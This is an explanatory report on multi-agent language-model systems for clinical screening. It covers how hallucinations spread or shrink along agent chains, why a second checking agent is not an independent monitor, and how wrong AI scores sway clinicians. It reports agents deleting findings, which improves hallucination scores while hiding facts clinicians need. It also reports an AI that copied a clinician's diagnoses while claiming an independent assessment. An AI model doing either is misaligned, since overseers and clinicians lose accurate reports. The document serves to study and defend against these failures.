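### When extra agents help

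Jang and colleagues measured whether several agents hallucinate less than one by comparing a single model with a panel, a debate and a hierarchy. In the panel, three specialist agents answered and a moderator kept only conclusions that at least two of them supported. In the debate, three agents revised their answers after reading each other's. In the hierarchy, three agents proposed answers, three more refined them and a final agent wrote the result.

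With four models and three tasks, this gave 36 comparisons. Hallucinations clearly decreased in four and clearly increased in eight, while the other 24 differences were too small to distinguish from chance. About two of 36 comparisons would look clear by chance alone, so chance is unlikely to explain all 12. Task scores improved in 23 comparisons, counting improvements of any size.

All four decreases came from GPT-5.4-mini, and the eight increases were spread over the other three models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, the share of hallucinated claims on exam-style questions rose from 29.7% when it worked alone to 35.1% in the debate. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made little difference.

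A further experiment suggests why the models differed. The researchers showed each model the errors in its own rationales and asked it to try again. GPT-5.4-mini cut its factual contradictions from 4.2% to 2.0% of claims, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not measurably improve on any type of error. A checking agent can therefore find an error that the original agent then fails to fix. The researchers note that this doesn't prove that the ability to correct errors explains the main result, because agents that work together also have to find the errors themselves.

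Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, which tested a system that recommends treatment for strokes caused by a blocked artery. One agent summarises the case, another component leads the model through four diagnostic steps, and a third limits the answer to four options. Averaged over six models, hallucinations appeared in 33.6% of cases with a single model and 20.6% with this system. Omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5%.

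The two studies are less at odds than they seem, because they differ in at least four ways.

One difference is that DeepSeek-R1 wrote the summaries for every model in the stroke system, so a small model such as Baichuan-M1-14B got help from a much larger one. When Jang and colleagues mixed models by replacing Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GPT-5.4-mini as the final writer in the hierarchy, factual contradictions fell from 14.8% to 4.4% of claims. But the rate for GPT-5.4-mini alone was 4.2%, so a clinic that can afford the stronger model for every step may gain little by adding the weaker one.

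The baselines also differed. The single models in the stroke study wrote free text, without the four diagnostic steps or the four options. Yan and colleagues tested the parts separately and found that short step-by-step instructions improved the accuracy of treatment recommendations by 6.3 percentage points, the fixed options by 3.8 and the summary by only 0.6. A single model could use the same steps and options. These figures are for accuracy, so they don't show what reduced the hallucinations, but they suggest that better instructions accounted for at least part of the reduction.

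Jang and colleagues counted the share of claims that were hallucinated, while the stroke study counted cases with at least one hallucination. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, a rationale with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing a false one (1 − 0.98^10), and a rationale with five claims has a 10% chance. A system that writes shorter rationales can therefore look safer on the stroke study's measure even if its claims are no more reliable.

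Finally, the tasks differed. Choosing a stroke treatment means applying a guideline to facts in the case description. Many exam questions depend on medical facts that the model must have learned in training, and agents that share a model cannot give each other a fact that the model never learned.

The useful comparison for the invented clinic is between its two agents and the best single model given the same instructions and record. If the single model does as well, the clinic can remove a handoff. Even the best version of the stroke system produced a hallucination in 10.9% of cases. At that rate, five or six of the clinic's 50 weekly rationales would contain one.

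### Whether an error grows or shrinks

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, offer a way to measure what a chain of agents does to errors. Their amplification factor compares the last agent's output with the first agent's:

amplification factor = hallucination score of the last output / hallucination score of the first output

A factor below 1 means that hallucinations decreased along the chain. On general-knowledge topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire, the factor was 0.84 for chains of two agents and 0.64 for chains of three.

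The average does not show what happened to individual claims as they passed from one agent to the next. The receiving agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, deleted 11.4%, left 21.3% false and made 7.3% worse. Deletion improves the hallucination score, but it can remove information that the clinician needs. If the second agent deleted "history of heart failure" from the man's findings, the clinician would no longer read a false diagnosis, but would also not learn that the man's doctor suspected heart failure and had asked for a scan. In the chains of three agents, factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9% while the hallucination score improved.

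Part of the improvement came from the choice of models. The averages show that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs and that Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had the lowest hallucination score, always went third. When the order was changed, chains ending with Llama scored about 0.27 and chains ending with GPT-5.3 about 0.33. GPT-5.3 had scored about 0.42 when it went first, so roughly 0.09 of the 0.15 drop remains even when it goes last. Small differences in this study deserve little weight, because it reports one comparison method's score as 0.333 in one table and 0.352 in another.

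Amplification can increase when a false claim is introduced from outside. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents exchanged answers to general-knowledge questions over five rounds. The amplification factor was 0.94 without interference. It rose to 1.28 when one agent planted false claims in the first round, and to 1.45 when the checking component was biased towards accepting unsupported claims. Oddly, the factor was lower when two agents planted matching false claims (1.12) than when one did, so the numbers are a rough guide at best. Both studies come from the same laboratory, and neither used clinical cases.

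Medical models have a similar weakness. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Omar and colleagues in which language models accepted false details from realistic patient stories and repeated them, often treating them as valid evidence. The clinic's second agent is in the same position when it receives the mistaken finding "history of heart failure", because nothing in the list of findings marks it as a mistake. A low amplification factor on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a chain will stop a misreading handed over as a finding.

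How much errors are amplified also depends on how the agents are connected. With planted errors, amplification was lowest (1.18) when Jamshidi arranged the agents in a ring, where each has few neighbours, and highest (1.45) when a few agents acted as hubs for the rest. The invented clinic has only two agents, but the patient's record works as a hub because every agent and every clinician reads it. An error that would affect one decision if it stayed in a rationale can affect every later decision once it is in the record. The clinic should therefore keep generated text out of the record until a clinician has checked it against the source, and should label any that is added as generated.

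### Why a second agent is not an independent check

Suppose that the screening agent misreads an important line in 5% of records, and that a second agent reading the same records also misreads 5%. The chance that both get a record wrong is:

joint error rate = first agent's error rate × second agent's error rate on the records the first got wrong

If two agents each misread 5% of a clinic's 1,000 weekly records and their errors are independent, both will misread the same record 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), or two or three records a week. If the second agent instead misreads half of the records the first misreads, the joint rate is 2.5% (0.05 × 0.5), or 25 records a week, ten times as high. A third agent that misread half of those 25 would still leave 12 or 13 that all three misread.

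The second agent's overall error rate is 5% in both cases, so the clinic cannot tell them apart by testing that agent alone. It has to give the second agent records that the screening agent is known to have misread, perhaps 100 of them. If the second agent misreads about five, the errors look independent, but if it misreads about 50, it catches only about half of the screening agent's errors.

There are several reasons to expect the worse result. The agents may run on the same model, as they did throughout the main comparisons by Jang and colleagues, and so miss the same things. Even agents built on different models may misread the same ambiguous abbreviation, because it is hard for any reader. An agent that sees the first agent's conclusion before reading the record may simply adopt that conclusion.

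Telling the second agent to be suspicious of the first is a poor remedy. In the blood-culture test described earlier, such a warning led the second agent to overrule the first almost every time, still without judging the evidence.

### Controls at the handoff

The screening agent can send its score with the lines it relied on (including their dates and authors), the strongest evidence against the score, and a list of any missing tests. Ordinary software should copy the lines from the record, because an agent that paraphrases "?HF" may lose the question mark again. The main drawback is the extra reading time. Thirty more seconds per patient adds 25 minutes a week for 50 flagged patients, but almost two hours for the 235 that the clinic would flag at a threshold of 40. The agent may also select quotations that make a weak case look strong, so the handoff needs to include the contrary evidence.

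**Fixed rules for missing information.** A rule in ordinary software can block a handoff until required information is present. Srivastava and colleagues built one for an agent that interviews patients about their symptoms. The agent cannot pass a patient to the diagnosing agent until it has covered all eight items in the OLDCARTS medical checklist: onset, location, duration, character, aggravating or relieving factors, radiation (whether the symptom spreads), timing and severity.

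In 150 cases with simulated patients, the interviewer covered an average of 2.4 features without the gate and 6.4 with it. But with the gate alone, diagnostic accuracy fell from 38.0% to 32.7%, or eight fewer correct cases, which could be chance. The full system reached 49.3%, but it generated five sets of diagnoses per patient and counted a case as correct if the right answer appeared in any of them. The study has no condition with five sets and no gate, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the extra guesses.

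This gate also has two weaknesses that a clinic should avoid. The software marks a feature as complete once the agent asks about it, even if the patient answers "I don't know." The system also goes on to diagnosis if the interview reaches 15 turns, even if features are still missing.

The invented clinic's gate should check for results instead of questions. It could require a recent NT-proBNP level and, if a doctor has requested an echo, the echo report. It should run before the screening agent assigns a score, so that it also protects patients who would have scored low. A record that fails should go to a member of staff, with no timeout that lets it through. This takes a lot of staff time if the list of required items is long. If 10% of records lacked something, staff would have 100 extra records to check each week, which would take five hours at three minutes each.

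The second agent can list its own findings from the record before it sees the screening agent's score and findings. Software then compares the two lists and reports the differences. For the man with lung disease, one list might contain "heart failure" and the other "suspected heart failure, scan requested". This order keeps the first agent's conclusion from influencing the second agent's list, but two agents that run on the same model can still make the same mistakes.

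The second agent must read all 1,000 records, not just the 50 flagged ones, to protect unflagged patients as well. If the lists differed on something important in 4% of records, the clinician would have 40 conflicts to resolve each week, which would take two hours at three minutes each. The clinic can reduce this work by ignoring differences that could not move a patient across the threshold or change the next step in care.

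When agents still disagree, the clinician should be able to see it. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing the votes, the dissenting agents' reasons, any unresolved contradictions and any answers that changed between rounds.

The alternative is to let a moderator drop minority claims, as in the panel Jang and colleagues tested. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the panel reduced factual contradictions from 5.6% to 4.9% of claims, but fabrications rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. A voting rule also removes correct observations that only one agent made. If the screen shows every disagreement, clinicians may learn to skip the warnings, so it should lead with conflicts that would change the decision. For the man, it would lead with the line "Heart failure suspected, not confirmed; scan result missing."

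**Tiered oversight** uses cheap checks on every case and passes doubtful ones up to a stronger model or a clinician. The case for it is largely economic, since the invented clinic cannot have a clinician read every record, and running the most capable model at every step may cost too much. The experiment with mixed models suggests that one strong model in a well-chosen position can bring most of the benefit. Yan and colleagues propose that such systems defer to a physician when information is missing or ambiguous, but they have not yet tested this in a working hospital.

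Everything then depends on what counts as doubtful. Srivastava and colleagues used disagreement among the five sets of diagnoses. Their entropy score is

H = −(1 / log₂ m) × Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

where *m* is the number of distinct diagnoses and *pⱼ* is the share of all listed diagnoses that are diagnosis *j*. The system marks a case as uncertain, for closer attention from a supervising agent, if H is above 0.5. The average was 0.93. Since H cannot exceed 1, at least 85% of cases must have been above 0.5, so the rule singled out hardly anyone.

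Part of the problem is that the formula can give the highest possible uncertainty even when the sets agree completely. Each set can contain several possible diagnoses, so if all five sets list the same three, each diagnosis has a share of one third and H equals 1, the maximum. A better rule would compare whole sets, or only the top diagnosis in each. The researchers left the supervising agent out of their tests, so its effect is unknown.

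Even a good measure of disagreement misses errors that the agents share. The panel that misdescribed the pathology image was unanimous at the end, so such a measure would not have flagged its error. The clinic should therefore also escalate cases that meet fixed criteria, such as a score that depends on a single line of the record, and send the clinician a random sample of cases with no disagreement.

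**Planting known errors.** The clinic can find out whether these controls work by putting false lines into copies of old records and seeing how far each one travels. DIASENTINEL's developers did this for their checking component, but a clinic needs to test the whole chain. Suppose the invented clinic plants 60 errors of the kind it fears, such as a suspicion rewritten as a diagnosis or a relative's illness attributed to the patient, in records whose patients score above the threshold. The results might look like this:

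| What happened to the planted error | Number |
|---|---|
| The screening agent rejected it | 24 |
| A fixed rule or the comparison of findings stopped it | 12 |
| The second agent corrected it | 6 |
| The second agent deleted it | 3 |
| It reached the clinician's screen | 15 |
| Total | 60 |

The second agent received 24 of the errors and corrected six, or 25%. With so few cases, its true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 47%, and even 47% would be too low for the clinic to rely on the agent. The fixed rules and the comparison stopped more errors than the second agent did, catching 12 of the 36 that reached them. Someone should read the 15 that got through and note how many were stated with more certainty as they were passed along, as when "?HF" became "known heart failure".

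A separate set of planted errors should lower the scores of patients who have the condition, so the clinic can count how many would drop below 60 and no longer be shown. The test should also include records without planted errors, since otherwise a control that stops every record would look perfect. The clinic should then repeat the test with each control switched off in turn, to learn what each one contributes and what happens if a checker fails. Checker failure caused the most amplification in Jamshidi's experiments.

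A clinician would need ten hours to write 60 realistic errors at ten minutes each, and the clinic would have to repeat the test after any change to a model or its instructions. The altered records must also stay on a separate system so that no planted diagnosis ends up in a real patient's file.

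## How a wrong score changes a clinician's decision

In the invented clinic's test, 15 of the 60 planted errors reached the clinician's screen. Whether they harm patients depends on what the clinician does next. Researchers have studied how clinicians respond to errors by deliberately giving some of them wrong advice and comparing their decisions with those of clinicians who got correct advice or none.

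### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias can lead a clinician to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem that the software did not flag. For example, a clinician might wrongly refer a man with lung disease because the software gave him a score of 82.

The second form can affect flagged patients too. If the rationale for the 71-year-old woman leaves out her heart attack, a clinician who assumes it covers everything important won't look for one.

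*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an older study in which wrong computer prompts made readers miss cancers that they had read correctly unaided.

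In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally with either label. An on-screen notice that the rationale is AI-generated is therefore unlikely, on its own, to keep clinicians from following wrong advice.

Clinicians can also trust software too little. Frequent false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In the invented clinic, 19 of the week's 50 flags are false, so the clinician might start to dismiss the true ones too.

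### Experiments with wrong advice

In a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Sánchez cautions that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

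Jabbour and colleagues surveyed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The clinicians read nine cases and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, as MDedge reported. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

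Other research has found smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software made clinicians 26% more likely to make an incorrect judgment.

Training in AI might be expected to help. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of it, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives these results:

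| Measure | Error-free advice | Advice with planted errors | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw difference is one average minus the other. The adjusted difference comes from a statistical model that allows for other influences on the scores.

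Both differences probably understate how much a wrong recommendation hurts the performance of a physician who reads it. If the averages cover all six cases and the errors hurt performance only in the three cases that contained them, the raw difference in those three was about 23 points. About 30% of the physicians never consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the difference was presumably even larger among those who did.

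The trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. It also does not show that the training was useless because, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group for comparison.

### The breast-imaging simulation

In the experiment closest to the invented clinic's workflow, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented cases (*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, October 2026). Each case included written imaging findings, an AI estimate of cancer risk, and a sentence interpreting the estimate. For each case, a resident saw either a correct or a wrong estimate. About half of the estimates were wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents gave each case a BI-RADS score and chose a next step, such as a biopsy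 or a follow-up scan.

| Share of management decisions that were correct | With a correct estimate | With a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage residents, malignant cases | 92% | 48% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced residents, malignant cases | 88% | 96% |

The wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced residents. They may have recognised that many of the estimates were wrong, because their median confidence in a wrong estimate was 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3 among early-stage residents. The apparent improvement in malignant cases could easily have been due to chance, since each of those percentages is based on 25 answers.

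Residents sometimes read a case correctly but still made the wrong management decision. When the AI's estimate was wrong and the resident had chosen the right BI-RADS category, the resident's management decision still followed the AI in 19.4% of cases. A clinic that checks only whether its clinicians can interpret a record would miss these errors.

These results don't show that experience protects clinicians in general. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study lost more than a third of their accuracy. They were reading images, and ten correct suggestions had already given them reason to trust the system. In the October study, the residents worked from written findings and about half of the estimates were wrong, which may have made the better-trained residents more cautious. All the advanced residents had also completed a breast-imaging rotation, so the study can't separate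 the effect of general experience from that of the rotation.

The study also had no arm without AI, so it's unclear how many of the mistakes would have happened anyway. The researchers counted a decision as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, but a resident can reach the same wrong answer alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often that happens. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant and some without. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it agreed with it in 55.8% of cases, while physicians who never saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 38.8%. The 17-point gap is a better estimate of the assistant's influence than the 55.8%, although it could be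 due to chance.

All these experiments used test cases. In a trial in real care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it reveals little about the consultations in which the chatbot was wrong.

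### Whether a fluent rationale makes it worse

A wrong score is probably more persuasive when it comes with a well-written explanation. A clinician who sees only a number may ask where it came from, but an explanation can make that question seem answered. Checking the explanation can take as much work as reading the record from scratch. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, some German trainees in general practice named fluent, plausible answers as a possible source of bias, and three recalled cases in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced.

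Orson Xu and colleagues tested how right and wrong AI advice affects skin diagnosis in a study of nearly 800 participants, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the results. Explanations written by a language model improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

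The physicians did, however, defer more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it before making their own judgment, especially when it came with an explanation. In the invented clinic, the clinician reads the score and the rationale before forming a judgment, which is the riskier order.

Explanations did little to protect clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. When predictions were biased, clinicians' accuracy was 63.9% with explanations and 61.7% without, a difference that could be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review from September 2026, similarly finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

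The evidence therefore supports the concern about fluency for laypeople and, to some extent, for clinicians who see the explanation first, but it doesn't show that rationales generally make experienced physicians less accurate. Much depends on how easily the reader can check the rationale's claims. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A clinician can easily check a rationale that quotes "?HF, echo requested" with its date and author, but has to go back through the whole record to check "known heart failure with worsening breathlessness".

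### Working out the decision error

The breast-imaging results allow a rough estimate of how often clinicians would make a wrong decision if a given share of scores were wrong:

decision error = (share of correct scores × error rate with correct scores) + (share of wrong scores × error rate with wrong scores)

Early-stage residents chose the wrong management in 22.7% of cases with a correct estimate and 54.7% with a wrong one. For advanced residents the rates were 9.3% and 10.7%. If 10% of scores are wrong, the formula gives:

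- Early-stage residents: 0.9 × 22.7% + 0.1 × 54.7% = 25.9%
- Advanced residents: 0.9 × 9.3% + 0.1 × 10.7% = 9.4%

The result changes with the share of wrong scores as follows:

| Share of scores that are wrong | Decision error, early-stage | Decision error, advanced |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% | 9% |
| 30% | 32% | 10% |
| 50% | 39% | 10% |

At that rate, wrong scores account for only 3.2 points of the 26% average, so most of it would remain even if every score were right. But for an individual patient, a wrong score more than doubles the chance that an early-stage resident makes a wrong decision. A clinic that tracks only its overall error rate could easily miss this increase.

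The estimate assumes that clinicians make decisions about real patients the way the residents did about written cases, a third of which were benign, a third intermediate and a third malignant. It also assumes that clinicians respond to a wrong score in the same way however rare wrong scores are. That is doubtful, because the residents saw a wrong estimate in half their cases, and people whose software is right nine times out of ten may trust it more. Finally, the estimate assumes that wrong scores are spread evenly over patients. If they fall mostly on difficult cases, where clinicians make more mistakes, the true decision error could be higher.

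The formula also assumes that the clinician sees every patient, but when the agent is used as a filter, the clinician sees only the patients it flags. In the invented clinic, the agent wrongly classifies 3.8% of all patients but 38% of the 50 it flags.

The breast-imaging results, broken down by type of case, give a better idea of what would happen to those 50 patients. In benign cases where the AI wrongly raised the risk, early-stage residents chose the wrong management 52% of the time and advanced residents 8%. In malignant cases where the AI's estimate was correct, early-stage residents chose wrongly 8% of the time and advanced residents 12%. A clinician with the early-stage residents' error rates would mishandle about ten of the 19 false alarms and two or three of the 31 true cases. With the advanced residents' rates, the clinician would mishandle one or two of the false alarms and about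 four of the true cases.

Neither clinician could help the 19 patients with heart failure whom the agent did not flag. If the agent's score were advisory, the same study suggests that the early-stage clinician would find about nine of these patients and the advanced clinician about 18. They would probably find fewer using real records, because the written cases set out the relevant findings clearly.

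The study had no arm in which participants worked without the AI, so it can't show whether the AI would do more good than harm. If early-stage residents would make a wrong decision in 30% of cases on their own, the AI would help them on average as long as fewer than about 23% of its estimates were wrong. If they would make a wrong decision in only 24% of cases, it would stop helping once about 4% of its estimates were wrong. A clinic needs to measure how often its clinicians make wrong decisions without the score before it can say how accurate the score has to be.

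### When AI advice helps

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from tasks where software marks a spot on an image. The MASAI trial in Sweden, which Sánchez reviews, assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their workload was 44% lower. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 54.8% of patients with computer-aided detection and 40.4% without it. In both tasks, the doctor can quickly check the spot the software marks.

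Helping clinicians reason through a whole case has proved harder. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians gained almost nothing from a tool that outperformed them. A clinic that guards only against automation bias may encourage the opposite error, in which clinicians reject good advice.

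Another randomized trial has tested open-ended diagnosis, although Sánchez treats the earlier one as the only such trial. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and scoring with 70 clinicians in 2026 and got better results. Their system made its own assessment and showed where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician's. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's assessment first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The 75% is the second group's score before they saw the AI's assessment, so part of their seven-point gain may come from a second look at the case. Still, the AI alone scored about the same in both trials, which suggests that much of the difference between the trials' results came from how clinicians worked with it.

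In the simulated consultations, Cusacovich and colleagues also found a benefit. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with the assistant and 62.3% without it. However, the physicians without the assistant had no reference material, and at least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

The clinic therefore wants clinicians to accept right scores and reject wrong ones, and it should judge any change to its screen by both. A warning that halves the number of wrong scores clinicians follow is no improvement if it also makes them reject many right ones.

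### Recording a judgment before seeing the score

The clinician could read the record, enter a provisional decision, and only then see the score and the rationale. For the man with lung disease, the clinician might write "breathlessness probably from the lungs, echo result needed". The clinician would then reconcile the score of 82 with that judgment instead of starting from the score.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance, and the *Nature Medicine* study found that physicians defer to the AI more when they see its answer first. However, in the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, although overall scores did not clearly differ by order.

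How often the AI was right may explain this. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI scored 87% alone, so deferring to it usually helped. Judging a case before seeing the AI's output protects the clinician when the AI is wrong, but may reduce accuracy somewhat when it is right. In the invented clinic, 38% of the agent's flags are false, so the clinic has more to gain from that protection. A clinic with a much more accurate agent might reasonably let clinicians see the score first.

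When the score determines which patients a clinician reviews, asking the clinician to make a judgment before seeing the score works poorly if the list contains only flagged patients, because the clinician already knows that each one scored at least 60. The clinic can fix this by adding the random sample of unflagged patients that it already needs to review, without marking who was flagged.

The invented clinic must also keep the clinician's provisional judgment from the agents until they have finished. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answer, but their preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports signs that it did not do so. In a sample of cases where the clinician had answered first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went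 first. A clinician who sees such a list may mistake a repetition of their own opinion for confirmation. The clinic can avoid this problem by storing the score and the rationale before the clinician opens the record.

Cases took an average of 57 seconds longer when the clinician went first, though this difference could be due to chance. Among participants who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds. For 50 patients a week, this would add about 48 to 77 minutes.

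Recorded judgments also let the clinic count how often clinicians change a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the AI's score, and how often they do the reverse. In Everett's trial, among clinicians who answered before consulting the AI, their own scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the consultation and fell in 12. A similar count in the invented clinic would show whether the AI's score does more good than harm.

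### Showing the evidence before the number

The clinician could first see the quotations, contrary evidence and missing tests from the screening agent. The score would appear only after the clinician had made a provisional decision, and the rationale would appear after the score. The checks on the rationale would have to run before the clinician saw it.

The case for this order is mostly indirect and rests on findings that early recommendations increase deference and that explanations help when they are easy to check. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that highlighting evidence isn't enough by itself. The software in the study underlined sentences in children's records that matched diagnostic criteria for autism and also displayed a suggested diagnosis. Trainees were right in 68.75% of cases when the suggestion was right and in none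 when it was wrong, even though the relevant text was on the screen. The zero appears to rest on only four decisions, so it is weak evidence. Clinicians who had completed their training were right in two-thirds of the cases with a wrong suggestion. Confidence was high whether or not the software was right.

The researchers showed the evidence and the suggestion together, so they did not test whether trainees would do better if the suggestion came later. The invented clinic could test this on old records with known diagnoses. The test should include some wrong scores, because if every score were right, clinicians could do well just by agreeing.

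Because the screening agent chooses the quotations, the clinician should have the full record open, not only the agent's selection, when making the first judgment.

### Showing uncertainty

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning signal helps physicians spot wrong advice. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

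The rating was an average from three language models of different families. According to the trial's registry record, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the light was red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%. The green light also came with a caution.

Physicians who saw the accuracy figure and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain from a change to the screen, although the true gain could be very small. Because the physicians saw both signals together, the trial can't show which of them helped.

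The trial's registered outcomes were the overall reasoning score and the score for the top diagnosis. Neither measures what physicians did when the signal was wrong, such as when a wrong recommendation had a green light. This gap matters in a working clinic, where the signal may be wrong more often than in the trial. The researchers inserted the trial's errors on purpose, so the three rating models had not made those mistakes themselves and had a fair chance of spotting them. If the rating models shared half of the screening agent's mistakes, nine or ten of the invented clinic's 19 false flags could get a green light, and the clinician would have less reason to examine those patients.

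Before a clinic uses a color to show whether several models agree on a score, it should count how many wrong scores get each color and test how clinicians respond when a wrong score is marked green. It could also show specific uncertainties, which are easier to check than a color. If the clinician sees "No echo result on file", they know what is missing and what to do about it, and the note doesn't depend on several models agreeing.

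### Protecting review time

Time pressure may make clinicians rely more on the score. An editorial published with the study by Jabbour and colleagues argued that time pressure probably compounds automation bias, but *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the findings as ambiguous and suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. So the clinic should allow time for checking and also make it quick, for example by linking each quotation to its place in the record.

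If the invented clinic lowered its threshold to 40 without giving the clinician more time, the two and a half hours now spent on 50 flagged patients would have to cover 235, at 38 seconds each. Nobody can read a record and form a judgment in that time, so the clinician would have little choice but to go by the score. With a fixed minimum time per record and a limit on records per session, the shortage of time would show up as a growing queue, and someone would have to decide whether to add staff or raise the threshold.

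### Authority to overrule

Many residents in the breast-imaging study who read a case correctly and then followed the AI may have lacked the confidence to act on their own reading. The researchers think trainees may use the AI's estimate for reassurance, though they did not measure this. A clinic can at least tell clinicians that they may overrule the score without permission and that managers will not count disagreements against them.

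Dusunceli Atman and colleagues cite recommendations that clinicians write a justification whenever they overrule the AI. This could backfire, because it makes accepting the score easier than overruling it, and the annotation experiment suggests that people will then correct fewer mistakes. A fairer rule would require a one-line reason whether the clinician accepts or overrules the score. "Refer: ankles swollen, NT-proBNP raised" is as easy to write as "Do not refer: echo normal in June", and "Refer: score 82" would show that the clinician had found no other reason.

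Clinicians have legal reasons to worry about both following and rejecting a recommendation. Sánchez explains that a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for a misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. The body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. A short reason drawn from the record helps the clinician defend either decision.

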